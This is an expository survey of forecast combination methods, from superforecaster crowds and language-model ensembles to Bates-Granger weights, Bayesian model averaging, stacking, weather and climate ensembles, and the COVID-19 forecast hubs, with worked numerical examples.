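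Prediction markets reduced bias, reduced noise and added information. In the one season that allowed a fair comparison, they improved forecasts more than any statistical method that didn't use past performance. A complex Bayesian method also did all three, but it did worse than a simple average on a transformed scale when most of the crowd belonged to the same team. The method assumed that people disagreed partly because they knew different things, but teammates had already shared what they knew.

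Choosing better forecasters improved accuracy more than averaging ordinary ones. Subtracting the 0.05 gain from averaging from the untrained individuals' scores leaves about 0.15, close to the 0.14 of a typical member of a trained team and well above the 0.08 of a typical superforecaster. These figures are only roughly comparable, because the questions differed and better methods of combining would lower the 0.15. For superforecasters, though, a plain average did as well at most time horizons as methods that used past performance.

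In *Crowd prediction systems*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2025) compared prediction markets and team polls, running each with either a large ordinary crowd or a small elite one. The small elite crowds were more accurate, while markets and polls did about equally well.

The superforecasters' accuracy doesn't show that one expert is better than a crowd. Superforecasters read one another's forecasts and arguments before settling on their own, so their individual scores already reflect some informal combining. The project also needed the scored records of thousands of people to identify them, and someone weighing several perspectives on a strategic choice seldom has such records.

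The time horizon also matters. Close to an event, attentive people pick up different pieces of news, so there is separate evidence to combine. Long before it, forecasters tend to be about equally ignorant and disagree mostly because of noise. For long-range questions, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues suggest telling everyone how often similar events have happened (the base rates) and then averaging their forecasts. Their analysis covered only the last 60 days before each outcome, on tournament questions that stayed open for no more than 180 days, so "long-range" here means weeks or months.

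### Crowds of language models

Anyone can easily gather many forecasts by putting the same question to several language models, or to one model many times. Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues (2024) averaged the forecasts of 12 models on 31 yes-or-no questions and compared the results with the forecasts of a crowd of 925 people in a three-month tournament. The models' combined forecasts were more accurate than answering 50% to every question, and their accuracy did not differ significantly from the human crowd's. With only 31 questions, though, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

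The models gave events an average probability well above 50%, although about half the events didn't happen. Averaging could not remove this bias because the models shared it. In a second experiment, two models became 17% to 28% more accurate after receiving the median human forecast, but averaging the human and machine forecasts improved accuracy even more.

Those models are now old. In the first results from ForecastBench, a benchmark launched in 2024 that asks about events whose outcomes aren't yet known, superforecasters were clearly ahead of the best model. An AI system has since won a Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest on the forecasting site Metaculus. It outscored the other individual entrants on that season's questions, but this doesn't show that it beat their combined forecast.

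Some forecasting systems average several outputs. In 2024, Danny Halawi and colleagues built one that searched for news, produced several forecasts and took their trimmed mean. It came close to the human crowd's accuracy but did not match it overall. A leaderboard scores only the final forecast, so it can't show how much averaging contributes. Measuring that would require scoring the individual forecasts and their average on the same questions.

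Averaging several runs of one model is likely to help little if the runs make mostly the same mistakes. Extremizing the average would also be unjustified if every run was given the same news, because ten runs that agree would then be based on no more evidence than one.

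## Averaging statistical models and choosing their weights

Running a statistical model on decades of old data gives it a longer scored record than most human forecasters have. In 1969 J. M. Bates and C. W. J. Granger showed how to turn such records into weights for two forecasts. Wang and colleagues credit the 1969 paper with popularizing combining forecasts.

### The best weights for two forecasts

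Suppose two forecasts are unbiased and have error variances v₁ and v₂. Let c be the covariance of their errors, which is the error correlation times the square root of v₁ × v₂. The combination has the smallest variance if the first forecast gets the weight

w = (v₂ − c) / (v₁ + v₂ − 2c)

and the second gets the rest.

If the variances are 1 and 4 and the errors are uncorrelated (c = 0), the better forecast gets 80% of the weight. The combined variance is 0.8, lower than either forecast's own. Equal weights would give a variance of 1.25, which is worse than using the better forecast alone.

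With a correlation of 0.5, c is 1 and the better forecast gets all the weight. The gap between the two forecasts then doesn't help predict the error in the better one, so including the weaker one brings no improvement. With a correlation of 0.8, the better forecast gets 133% and the weaker one −33%. If the better forecast is 10 and the weaker one is 13, the combined forecast is 9. It is lower than both because the weaker forecast tends to make the same errors as the better one on a larger scale, so when the weaker one is higher, both are probably too high. *The forecast combination puzzle*, by Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, shows that in general both weights lie between 0 and 1 only if the correlation is below the ratio of the smaller standard deviation to the larger, which here is one half.

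As with two human advisers, the best weights should never do worse than a plain average or the better forecast alone, but finding them requires knowing the variances and correlation of the forecasts' errors.

### The forecast combination puzzle

In practice, forecasters have to estimate the weights from past errors, and the weighted average often does worse than a simple one. The economists James Stock and Mark Watson named this the forecast combination puzzle in 2004, after finding it in their own comparisons of economic forecasts. Wang and colleagues list many other cases. In one study, few of the methods tested on forecasts of GDP growth and unemployment beat the simple average. In another, weights from ordinary regression did very badly when there were many forecasts to combine.

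The usual explanation is that errors in estimating the weights cost more than the better weights gain. Claeskens and colleagues show this with a short formula. If the estimated weight is right on average and independent of the forecasts, the estimation adds

(variance of the estimated weight) × (variance of the difference between the forecasts)

to the variance of the combination. In the example with uncorrelated errors and variances of 1 and 4, the forecasts' difference has a variance of 5. If the estimated weight averages 80% with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the combined variance rises from 0.8 to 0.8 + 0.04 × 5 = 1, and the advantage over the better forecast is gone. With a standard deviation of 30 points it rises to 1.25, the same as for equal weights.

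For two forecasts, the formula implies that estimating the weight beats equal weighting only if the estimate's standard deviation is smaller than the distance between the best weight and 50%. If the error variances are 1 and 1.5, the best weight on the more accurate forecast is 60%, so the estimate's standard deviation must be below 10 percentage points. When the forecasts are similarly accurate, estimating the weight can improve the average only slightly, and doing so takes a lot of data.

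Estimating the weights can also bias a combination of unbiased forecasts. Forecasters usually fit the models and the weights to the same data, so the weights and the forecasts are correlated.

Claeskens and colleagues tested their account on a simulated series in which each value depends on the previous two. One forecast used the latest value and the other the value before it. Thirty past observations determined the weights. They ran each setting a million times. The table gives error variances for three settings. The figures for the better forecast alone follow from the formulas in their paper.

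| Error variances of the two forecasts | Better forecast alone | Equal weights | Estimated weights, ignoring correlation | Estimated weights, full formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1.190 | 1.032 | 1.034 | 1.067 |
| One 1.3 times the other | 1.490 | 1.464 | 1.441 | 1.464 |
| One 2.3 times the other | 2.316 | 2.706 | 2.320 | 2.284 |

When the forecasts were equally accurate, the full formula did about 3% worse than equal weights. For the pair that differed most in accuracy, equal weighting did 17% worse than the better forecast alone. Combining that pair with estimated weights did roughly as well as the better forecast, without anyone needing to know in advance which one was better.

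Weights that ignore the correlation came first or within 2% of first in all three settings. They make each forecast's weight proportional to one divided by its error variance, as in Karnofsky's formula. Bates and Granger had already suggested this shortcut, and Jeremy Smith and Kenneth Wallis (2009) recommended it if weights are to be estimated at all. The case for it gets stronger as forecasts are added, because the number of variances and covariances to estimate otherwise rises from 3 with two forecasts to 55 with ten and 1,275 with fifty.

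Smith and Wallis also found that the simple average's advantage over estimated weights can be too small to matter in practice, as in an example from Stock and Watson's earlier work. But estimated weights are sometimes better. Winkler and Makridakis (1983) tried five ways of estimating weights in *The Combination of Forecasts* and found two that were more accurate overall than both the individual methods and their unweighted average.

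### Attempts to solve the puzzle

Part of the disagreement may come from comparing combinations with different aims. In *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, Qian, Rolling and colleagues (2015) distinguish "combining for adaptation", which tries to do as well as the best candidate forecast without knowing which it is, from "combining for improvement", which tries to beat every candidate. In the simulated example, combining the pair that differed most in accuracy could hardly improve on the better forecast, so a good method had to adapt. When the pair was equally accurate, combining could improve on both by a lot, and equal weights were ideal. Qian and colleagues argue that using a method without considering which situation applies can produce the puzzle. They propose adding the simple average to the candidates so the weighting method can fall back on it, and report that this largely solves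 the problem.

In *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023) argue more radically that the puzzle is a product of the methods researchers use. They say the usual way of producing combined forecasts gives tests of accuracy low power, so the tests can miss real differences between weighting schemes, and the simple average then looks as good as any other. They show that more efficient estimation can avoid the problem where feasible, and illustrate this with daily financial returns.

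If they are right, many of the ties between equal and estimated weights are weak evidence about which is better. That doesn't help a forecaster with a short record, who lacks the data to find better weights. Researchers still disagree about the role of estimation error. Wang and colleagues describe a 2022 analysis that contradicts Claeskens and colleagues. It found that in large samples all the variability in a combination's performance comes from fitting the individual models, and none from estimating their weights.

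Some methods fall between equal weights and the full formula. Some of these forbid negative weights, and others drop the weakest forecasts and pull the weights of the rest towards equality. Screening forecasts can also improve equal weighting, as it did for select crowds. Wang and colleagues describe a method that removes models less accurate than a naive benchmark, as well as pairs of models whose errors are highly correlated. Equal weighting has done well partly because the pools already contained reasonable forecasts, so its record is weak support for giving equal weight to every perspective someone can think of.

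### Bayesian model averaging

Bates and Granger based their weights on past errors. Bayesian model averaging instead weights each model's prediction by the probability that it is the true model, given the data. For models M₁, M₂ and so on, the combined prediction is

P(outcome | data) = P(M₁ | data) × P(outcome | M₁, data) + P(M₂ | data) × P(outcome | M₂, data) + …

and each weight comes from Bayes' theorem:

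P(M₁ | data) = P(data | M₁) × P(M₁) / [P(data | M₁) × P(M₁) + P(data | M₂) × P(M₂) + …]

P(M₁) is the model's prior probability, before anyone looks at the data. P(data | M₁) measures how well the model predicted the data. If the model has adjustable parameters, P(data | M₁) is the average probability of the data over all their values, weighted by how plausible each value seemed beforehand.

Suppose one model gives a 60% chance of rain every day and another gives 40%, and we start by treating the two models as equally likely to be right. Each wet day multiplies the odds in favour of the first model by 60/40 = 1.5, and each dry day divides them by 1.5. After 52 wet days and 48 dry ones, the odds are 1.5⁴, or about 5 to 1. The first model then has a weight of 84% and the combined forecast is 57%.

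Now suppose neither model is true and it really rains on 52% of days. After 1,000 days, with 520 wet and 480 dry, the odds in favour of the 60% model are 1.5⁴⁰, or about 11 million to 1. The combined forecast is almost exactly 60%, which is further from the truth than it was after 100 days. An equal average of the two models would have given 50%, and weights of 60% and 40% would have given exactly 52%.

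The method goes wrong here because it applies Bayes' theorem on the assumption that one of the candidates produced all the data. The weights express uncertainty about which one, and more data reduces that uncertainty until one model has nearly all the weight. If no candidate is true, the weight still goes to the one closest to the truth.

Minka (2002), in *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination*, therefore calls the method "soft model selection". He was responding to a study that ranked it last among several ways of combining models. In his example, points belong to a class if they lie inside at least two of three overlapping circles, and each circle is one hypothesis about where the class lies. A majority vote of the circles classifies every point correctly. Bayesian model averaging moves its weight onto one circle as data accumulate, so its accuracy falls. Minka adds that the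 weight would shift to one hypothesis even if two hypotheses had error rates of 20% and 19.99%.

His remedy is to keep the Bayesian method but change the hypotheses, so that each is a particular weighted combination of the original models. In the circles example, the method would then settle on the equal vote. The same distinction applies to perspectives on a decision. It makes sense to weight them by their probability of being true if exactly one can be right, but when each captures part of the truth, growing evidence for one is no reason to drop the others.

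### Measured gains from Bayesian averaging

Even with these limits, averaging can be better than picking one model and ignoring the uncertainty about that choice. Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues (1999) argue in *Bayesian model averaging* that ignoring this uncertainty makes statisticians overconfident and leads them to make riskier decisions than they realise.

*A brief overview of Bayesian Model Averaging* (Sroka, Lee and colleagues, 2006) discusses an example from a clinical trial of patients with primary biliary cirrhosis, a liver disease. After eight incomplete records were removed, the data covered 304 patients, 123 of whom had died, and included 15 possible predictors of survival. The most probable model had a posterior probability of only 17%, and a model published earlier by other researchers had 5%, so relying on any single model meant ignoring most of the probability.

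Hoeting and colleagues fitted the models to half of the data and tested them on the other half. Bayesian averaging scored 217.1 on a logarithmic penalty, where lower is better, compared with 220.7 for a single model chosen by a standard stepwise procedure and 221.6 for the most probable model. The test half included 61 deaths, so the 3.6-point difference between averaging and the stepwise model means that averaging gave each patient who died about 6% more probability, on average, relative to the others still at risk. Of the patients that averaging put in its high-risk group, 81% died, compared with 75% for the stepwise model's group and 72% for the most probable model's.

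This comparison meets the harder standard, because averaging beat single models that researchers could have chosen in advance by ordinary methods. But the gain was small. In comments published with the paper, one discussant calculated standard errors of five or six percentage points for those death rates and called the result "hardly a rousing victory for BMA". He thought repeating the random split many times would probably make the difference statistically significant, though still not large in practical terms.

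In another example, Hoeting and colleagues predicted body fat from 13 simple measurements. The most probable model had a probability of 14%, and the top ten together had 57%. The same discussant tried putting all 13 measurements into one model. Its 90% prediction intervals contained the true value for 86.4% of the test cases, better than any of the single models with selected predictors but no better than Bayesian averaging. When he simulated a similar dataset ten times as large, the full model's figure rose to 89.2%. This suggests that averaging helps most when data are scarce relative to the number of possible predictors.

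### Stacking

Stacking means choosing the weights that make the combined prediction most accurate on data the models were not fitted to. In its simplest form, the statistician sets aside one observation, fits every model to the rest and records each model's prediction for the missing one. After doing this for every observation, the statistician chooses the weights that would have made the combined predictions most accurate.

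The aim is for the combination to predict well, so none of the models has to be true. In the rain example, stacking would test different mixtures of the 60% and 40% forecasts against the 520 wet days and 480 dry ones. It would choose a weight of 0.6 for the 60% forecast and 0.4 for the 40% forecast, which gives the correct forecast of 52%. More data would make the estimates of these weights more precise, rather than shifting all the weight to one model.

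Holding data back also prevents complicated models from getting high weights just because they fit old data closely. A model that memorised the old data would have no errors on it, so a method that set weights by those errors alone would give that model all the weight.

Statisticians first used stacking for single-number predictions. In *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017) extended it to whole probability distributions. Their weights can optimise any proper score, meaning one that rewards honest probabilities. In simulations and on real data, they compared this method with Bayesian model averaging, the original stacking, and two approximate methods that base weights on each model's estimated predictive accuracy. They recommended stacking of distributions, or the more stable of the two approximations when computing time is short.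 They call Bayesian model averaging "flawed" when the true model is not among the candidates. *A Cheat Sheet for Bayesian Prediction* (2023) also cites work in which stacking could be more robust, possibly because it tests the weights on unseen data.

Stacking can only do as well as the best mixture of its models. Yoo (2018), in *Discussion on Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions*, points out that the truth is not always a mixture of the models. Suppose total sales are the sum of household and business purchases, and one model predicts household purchases of 40 while the other predicts business purchases of 60. The total is 100, but any weighted average of the two predictions with positive weights that add up to one lies between 40 and 60. Adding the predictions gives the right total, but this requires knowing how the models relate to each other.

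Mixing distributions also counts disagreement between models as extra uncertainty. If two models expect growth of 1% and 5%, each with a standard deviation of one point, an equal mixture has a mean of 3% and a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. Wang and colleagues note that the mixture can therefore be underconfident even when every member is well calibrated, which is the problem that extremizing tries to correct for yes-or-no events. The extra width can help when the members are overconfident.

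### The M competitions

The best-known tests of these methods are the M competitions, which the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis has organised since the early 1980s. The first covered 1,001 data series, and the simple average outperformed the individual methods. As more methods were averaged, accuracy improved and varied less.

The M4 competition had 100,000 series, which gave sophisticated weights a much better chance of doing well. Wang and colleagues report that an equal-weight combination came third on the yearly series, and that the median of four simple models came sixth for point forecasts. But the method that came second learned its weights. It used 42 features of each series, such as trend or seasonality, to decide how to weight nine standard models. The top three methods all learned from the whole dataset instead of treating each series separately.

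This fits the estimation-error explanation. A single series often has too few past errors to estimate weights reliably, but 100,000 series can be used to learn which kinds of model suit which kinds of data. Learning from a collection works only if the new series resembles those in it.

No single weighting method has dominated since. Wang and colleagues describe a 2021 comparison that used series from the M3, M4 and M5 competitions and a database of American economic statistics. The best method varied by source, but simple averages improved accuracy more, on average, than the complex methods did.

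### What the weights require

All these methods need forecasts of the same target. A forecaster can average two predictions of next year's inflation, but not a prediction of inflation and a judgment that a policy is unfair. Equal weighting needs nothing else, but it depends on what counts as a separate model. If three of four models are variants of one economic theory, equal weighting gives that theory 75% of the weight. Splitting the theory into more variants would raise its share without any new evidence.

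Choosing unequal weights also requires past outcomes, and the models' errors must be comparable. A model scored only on calm years will look better than an equally good one scored during a recession. Past errors must also resemble future ones. When the economy changes, weights based on old data can do worse than equal weights, and Wang and colleagues recommend the simple average then. When records are short, they recommend either the simple average or weights that ignore correlations between the models' errors. Epidemic forecasters can score the same models every week, so they are in a better position to train weights.

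Without any outcomes, the weights in Bayesian model averaging are just the prior probabilities that someone assigned to the models. The method also needs a list of models that includes the true one, and each model must assign a probability to the observed data. An informal perspective, such as trust in an organisation's leadership, rarely provides one. Stacking doesn't need the list to include the true model, but it needs held-out outcomes to compare one set of weights with another.

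## Weather and climate ensembles

Weather services check their forecasts against observations every day, so they have one of the longest scored records of combined forecasts. But many weather ensembles are initial-condition ensembles, which use a single model run many times from slightly different estimates of the current weather. Multi-model ensembles combine forecasts from different models.

Running one model from 50 starting states is like following one chain of argument with 50 versions of its uncertain inputs. If the model is wrong, all 50 forecasts share the error. Palmer, Doblas-Reyes and Hagedorn, in *Development of a European Multi-Model Ensemble System for Seasonal to Inter-Annual Prediction*, warn that seasonal ensembles that vary only the starting state give unreliable measures of predictability, because the model's equations are uncertain too. Forecasters can partly allow for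 this by varying the model's parameters or adding random disturbances to its physics. A multi-model ensemble also varies the model's basic structure, so it is the only kind that resembles consulting several perspectives.

### How weather services make an ensemble forecast

A weather service first combines recent observations with an earlier forecast to estimate the current state of the atmosphere. It then creates slightly different versions of that estimate. At the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), as *Multivariate phase-space interpretation of ensemble forecasts* (2026) describes, the starting state of member i is

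xᵢ = x + (eᵢ − ē) + sᵢ

where x is the best estimate. The centre also makes several parallel estimates, and eᵢ − ē is the difference between one of them and their mean, which reflects uncertainty about the current weather. The last term, sᵢ, adds a disturbance of a kind that tends to grow quickly.

The model then calculates the weather forward from each starting state. Small differences grow because the atmosphere is chaotic, so the members drift apart. If 15 of 50 members have frost in a town on Thursday morning, the raw forecast is a 30% chance of frost.

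Raw ensembles from physical models tend to be biased and too narrow, so forecasters correct them using past errors. One common method replaces the individual forecasts with a bell curve. Its mean is a₀ + a₁ × (ensemble mean) and its variance is b₀ + b₁ × (ensemble variance). Forecasters fit the four constants to earlier forecasts and observations.

If an ensemble is well calibrated, its mean is the single forecast with the lowest expected squared error, because unpredictable details that differ between members largely cancel. The spread of the members shows how far the weather may depart from the mean. Over many forecasts, the average variance of the members should roughly equal the average squared error of the ensemble mean. If the variance is smaller, the ensemble is overconfident.

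The mean can also describe weather that cannot happen. Suppose a storm will drop 50 mm of rain on one of five towns, and each of five members puts it over a different town. The mean forecast is 10 mm in every town, which no member predicts. Its squared errors add up to 2,000, compared with an average of 4,000 for the individual members, so the mean is more accurate by this measure. But if 40 mm causes a flood, the mean gives no warning of one, whereas the separate members imply a 20% chance of a flood in each town.

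### Seven models in DEMETER

The European project DEMETER tested multi-model ensembles on seasonal forecasts. *The rationale behind the success of multi-model ensembles in seasonal forecasting* (Hagedorn, Doblas-Reyes and Palmer, 2005) analysed its results for 1980 to 2001. On each of four start dates a year, seven models of the atmosphere and ocean each produced nine six-month forecasts. Pooling the forecasts from each date with equal weights gave an ensemble of 63 members.

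The table shows how well forecasts predicted whether average summer temperatures in the tropics would be above normal. The Brier skill score is the fraction by which a forecast improves on the Brier score from always forecasting the event's long-run frequency. A score of 0 means no improvement, and 1 means a perfect forecast.

| Ensemble | Years | Members | Brier skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst single model | 1980–2001 | 9 | −0.06 |
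| Best single model | 1980–2001 | 9 | 0.10 |
| All seven models | 1980–2001 | 63 | 0.20 |
| ECMWF's model alone | 1987–1999 | 54 | 0.17 |
| Random members from all seven | 1987–1999 | 54 | 0.22 |

The combined forecast did about twice as well as the best single model, and improved calibration and discrimination. Part of the advantage probably came from having more members, since ECMWF's model did quite well with 54. But the combined forecast still did better when both ensembles were the same size.

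Another comparison of equal-sized ensembles covered tropical summer rainfall. Some pairs of poor models did worse than ECMWF's model, one of the best, but every combination of three or more models beat it.

The best single model was also hard to identify, because it kept changing. Hagedorn and colleagues compared seven models' forecasts of sea temperatures in the part of the Pacific where El Niño develops, for four seasons and two lead times. Six of the seven came first in at least one of the eight cases. The best model in each case had a correlation with the observed temperatures at most 8% lower than the ensemble's. But one model that came first in three cases had a correlation 30% lower than the ensemble's in another. Hagedorn and colleagues conclude that the main advantage of combining models is consistency, since users have to choose a model before they know which will do best.

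In one of their examples, two of the seven models were certain that the sea temperature at one point in the Pacific would be more than 1°C above normal, and the other five gave this no chance. The temperature did exceed that threshold, so the two models got a perfect Brier score of 0 and the five got 1, for an average of about 0.71. The ensemble gave a probability of about 30% and scored 0.49. Its probability was still below 50%, but someone who relied on one of the five would have ruled out what happened.

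### When a weaker model helps

Hagedorn and colleagues accepted that if one model were better than the rest in every respect, adding the others would make its forecasts worse. But Weigel, Liniger and Appenzeller (2008), in *Can multi-model combination really enhance the prediction skill of probabilistic ensemble forecasts?*, found that adding a weaker model can improve even a consistently better model's forecasts if the models are overconfident.

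In a simple example of the mechanism, two forecasters each predict whether a season will be warm, which happens half the time. A is right 75% of the time and B 65%, and their errors are independent. If both always claim certainty, A's Brier score is 0.25 and B's is 0.35, where lower is better, but the average of their forecasts scores 0.194. The average does better because it is 50% whenever they disagree, which removes much of their false certainty.

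Now suppose both are well calibrated, so that A gives its preferred answer 75% and B gives its preferred answer 65%. A alone scores 0.1875 and the average scores 0.189, so adding B makes the forecast slightly worse.

Weigel and colleagues found the same contrast in simulated ensembles. Combining overconfident ensembles gave better forecasts than the best single ensemble, but it did not really help ensembles that were already reliable. In real seasonal forecasts, they also found that the benefit of combining was linked to overconfidence. Weigel's later review, *Multimodels on seasonal and multidecadal time-scales*, adds that the weaker model must still contain useful information. A model that cannot represent El Niño, for example, would lower the accuracy of an ensemble whose other models can.

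Instead of averaging, forecasters could recalibrate one model to correct its overconfidence. In the example, recalibrating A gives a slightly better score than averaging the two overconfident forecasts. Weigel reports that in many real cases recalibrated single models do as well as multi-model ensembles, or better. Combining models has an advantage in principle, because it can cancel their separate errors and keep the signal they share, whereas recalibration removes some of the signal. But the models' errors are often too similar to cancel. Several studies suggest that using both methods works best.

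Both methods must be trained on past forecasts. Weigel describes a test with two seasonal forecasting systems in which unequal weights beat equal ones when researchers had 40 years of data to set them, but equal weights did better with less than 20 years. The result with less data matches the forecast combination puzzle in economics.

### Climate projections

Climate projections lack even a short record of this kind, because their outcomes lie decades away. Scientists can test climate models against past observations, but they have already used many of those observations to adjust the models. A good match with the past may also be weak evidence that a model will be accurate in a warmer world, where processes that are minor now could become important. Weigel cites several studies that found only a weak relation between how well models reproduce the present climate and what they project. He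 therefore considers equal weighting the safer choice for many purposes.

Equal weighting is difficult too, because research centres share code, data and assumptions. David Masson and Reto Knutti (2011) grouped climate models by how similar their simulations were. According to Weigel, models from the same institution, or with versions of the same atmospheric model, mostly ended up in the same group. Weighting every climate model equally therefore counts a widely copied atmospheric model several times.

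Christopher Pennell and Thomas Reichler (2011) estimated that 24 climate models contained only about as much information as eight independent ones. An average correlation of just 0.09 between the models' errors would be enough to cause that loss.

The membership of these ensembles depends largely on which centres had the money and interest to take part. Nobody designed them to cover the full range of plausible models, and adding or removing a model can noticeably change the spread.

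Scientists also disagree about how to interpret the spread. Some treat each model as the truth plus its own error. If 20 independent models have a standard deviation of 0.5°C, the uncertainty of their mean is only about 0.11°C, and it shrinks further as models are added. Others treat the real climate as one more member of the ensemble. The uncertainty is then about 0.51°C, and adding models hardly reduces it. Weather forecasters could check which assumption fits better, but climate scientists can't yet do so for the distant future.

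These problems also affect what agreement among models can show. The philosopher Wendy Parker argued in 2011 that agreement among climate models does not by itself make a projection likely to be true. Agreement would do so if at least one of the models was likely to be right on that question, because models that all agree are either all right or all wrong. A strong record on similar questions or coverage of the plausible ways of modelling the climate could justify that assumption, but climate ensembles generally have neither.

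Agreement can still raise confidence in a projection if the models are much less likely to agree on it when it is false. Suppose each of five models always supports a true projection and supports a false one 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, all five will support about one false projection in 3,000, so their agreement multiplies the odds that a projection is true by about 3,000. But if there is a 10% chance that a shared mistake would make all of them support a false projection, agreement multiplies the odds by at most 10. Other evidence, such as observations or basic physics, may also support the projection.

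Likewise, when several perspectives on a decision support the same conclusion, their agreement is evidence for it only if they would have been less likely to agree had it been false.

### Machine-learned ensembles

Machine-learned weather models use patterns in past weather instead of solving physical equations at each step. Some are now more accurate than the older physical ensembles on many measures. GenCast, which Ilan Price and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in *Nature*, produces an ensemble from one type of learned model. In their tests, it beat ECMWF's physical ensemble on 97.2% of 1,320 combinations of weather variable, altitude and lead time. Both systems are ensembles, so the gain came from a better model and not from combining GenCast with the older one.

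ECMWF runs its own machine-learned ensemble, AIFS ENS, alongside its physical one and starts both from the same set of initial states. ECMWF reported improvements of up to 25% over the physical ensemble, although AIFS ENS did worse on temperatures high in the atmosphere. ECMWF introduced a second version in May 2026. It scored worse in the Arctic than the first, but according to ECMWF's *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1*, it still generally predicted Arctic surface temperatures better than the physical ensemble did.

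The physical system did better in other tests. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) compared 50-member forecasts of wind speed ten metres above the ground from the physical ensemble and the first version of the AI ensemble. Before statistical correction, the physical ensemble was substantially more accurate at every lead time. The same study cites ECMWF results in which the AI ensemble did better in the tropics and most of the northern hemisphere but worse in the south, so which ensemble is more accurate depends on the place and the test.

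NOAA, the American weather and ocean agency, combines both types. *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes a learned ensemble that NOAA built by adapting Google DeepMind's GraphCast model. Its 31 members use the physical ensemble's starting states and different versions of the model's internal settings. It needs about 9% of the physical ensemble's computing resources. The developers called its accuracy comparable to the physical ensemble's, though NOAA's *NCEP AIGEFS/HGEFS Operational Verification* now claims an extra day of useful forecasts.

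Pooling these 31 members with the 31 physical ones produces a hybrid that consistently beats both ensembles across the main weather variables. The gain comes from combining the two ensembles. Little of it comes from having more members, because going from 31 to 62 members of one well-calibrated model would lower the mean's squared error by only about 1.6%. The learned ensemble's overconfidence may explain more of the gain, since insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025) lists its range of outcomes as an area for improvement. The hybrid predicts hurricanes' tracks better than the physical ensemble does but their intensity less well, so combining did not preserve every strength of its members.

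*Hybrid ensemble forecasting combining physics-based and machine-learning predictions through spectral nudging* (2026) tries to keep such strengths by steering the large-scale weather in each physics-based ensemble member towards a machine-learning forecast, while leaving the smaller details to the physical model. Unlike a plain average, this requires knowing what each model does well.

Sop Nkuiate, Evans and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest test of whether AI models add a benefit that physical models don't. In *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend*, they combined ECMWF's AI ensemble with the Met Office's regional physical ensemble to forecast British temperatures one to five days ahead. The combination was more accurate than either ensemble alone at every lead time. Replacing the AI ensemble with ECMWF's physical one worked almost as well,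 so the benefit did not depend on using AI. A blend of all three was the most accurate overall.

Combining ECMWF's physical and AI ensembles helped less than combining either one with the Met Office's. ECMWF trained its AI model on historical data produced with its physical model, so the two share some errors even though they use different methods. At two days ahead, the diversity term lowered the error of this blend by about 9%, compared with 12% for the Met Office and AI blend and 11% for the Met Office and ECMWF physical blend.

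Sop Nkuiate and colleagues present this as evidence for diversity, but those percentages differ only slightly. They acknowledge that the members' own accuracy affected the overall scores more than diversity did, and the blend of ECMWF's two ensembles lacked the Met Office model, which was the most accurate up to four days ahead.

Their blends also benefited somewhat from hindsight. At each lead time, they gave 80% of the weight to whichever model had been more accurate over the same months they used to score the blends. A forecaster would have had to choose the model to favor from earlier results, which might have made the gain smaller.

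## Ensemble forecasts in the COVID-19 forecast hubs

During the COVID-19 pandemic, dozens of independent teams forecast the same numbers every week. Forecast hubs collected and combined these forecasts, then scored them once the outcomes were known. Researchers could compare means, medians and trained weights on the same models, which gives unusually direct evidence on whether to limit the influence of extreme forecasts.

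### How the hubs worked

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) set up the US hub in April 2020 with a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. Universities, companies, government agencies and individuals took part, using whatever methods and data they liked. Some models simulated how infection spreads through a population, while others extended recent trends. By May 2022, the hub had over 92 million predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*.

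All teams used a common format. For deaths, they gave 23 quantiles for the number each state would report in each of the next four weeks. If a team's 90% quantile is 120 deaths, the team sees a 90% chance of 120 deaths or fewer. The hub combined the forecasts from every model with a complete set of quantiles into an ensemble, one quantile level at a time. CDC used the ensemble in its public communications. A European hub with a similar design opened in March 2021 and covered 32 countries.

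### The weighted interval score

The hubs' main measure of accuracy was the weighted interval score, which rewards narrow ranges that contain the outcome. A team's 25% and 75% quantiles, for example, are the ends of its 50% interval, which should contain the outcome half the time. If an interval should miss the outcome a share α of the time, its penalty is

(α/2) × (width of the interval) + (distance by which the outcome falls outside it)

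Suppose a team's 50% interval runs from 40 to 60 deaths. If 55 people die, the penalty is 0.25 × 20 = 5. If 30 die, it is 5 + 10 = 15. A team with a narrower interval, from 48 to 52, would get penalties of 4 and 19, so it scores slightly better when the outcome is close to its interval and much worse when the outcome is far away.

The full score adds half the median forecast's error to the penalties for all the intervals, then divides the total by the number of intervals plus a half. Lower scores are better. The first team gave a median of 50 and only that one interval, so its score for 30 deaths would be (10 + 15)/1.5, or about 16.7.

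Researchers usually report scores relative to a baseline model, which predicts that the latest weekly number will continue, with a margin of uncertainty based on past changes. A relative score of 0.8 means 20% less error than the baseline. The calculation also adjusts for differences in which weeks and places each team covered.

### How well the ensemble forecast deaths

*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) compared 28 models, including the ensemble and the baseline, over 79 weeks from April 2020 to October 2021.

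| Forecast of deaths | Relative score |
|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.61 |
| Best single model | 0.63 |
| Median of the 26 single models | 0.89 |
| Baseline | 1.00 |
| Worst single model | 3.17 |

The ensemble had about 31% less error than the median model but only 3% less than the best one, UMass-MechBayes. UMass-MechBayes's success probably wasn't luck, because it was among the three most accurate models in three of the pandemic's four phases. A user who followed the accuracy scores might have identified it after a while, though not at the start.

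The ensemble's main advantage was consistency. It was the only model to rank in the top half for more than 75% of its forecasts, and the only one to beat the baseline in every location. But it gave the best forecast less often than any other model. Its 95% intervals contained the outcome 90% of the time, while most models' intervals were much too narrow.

Forecasts for four weeks ahead had about 76% more error than those for one week ahead. Two teams forecast 20 weeks ahead for all 50 states, and their errors at 20 weeks were 2.9 to 4 times as large as at one week. Up to four weeks ahead, though, the models' advantage over the baseline generally grew, because the baseline assumes no change, which becomes less realistic as the weeks pass.

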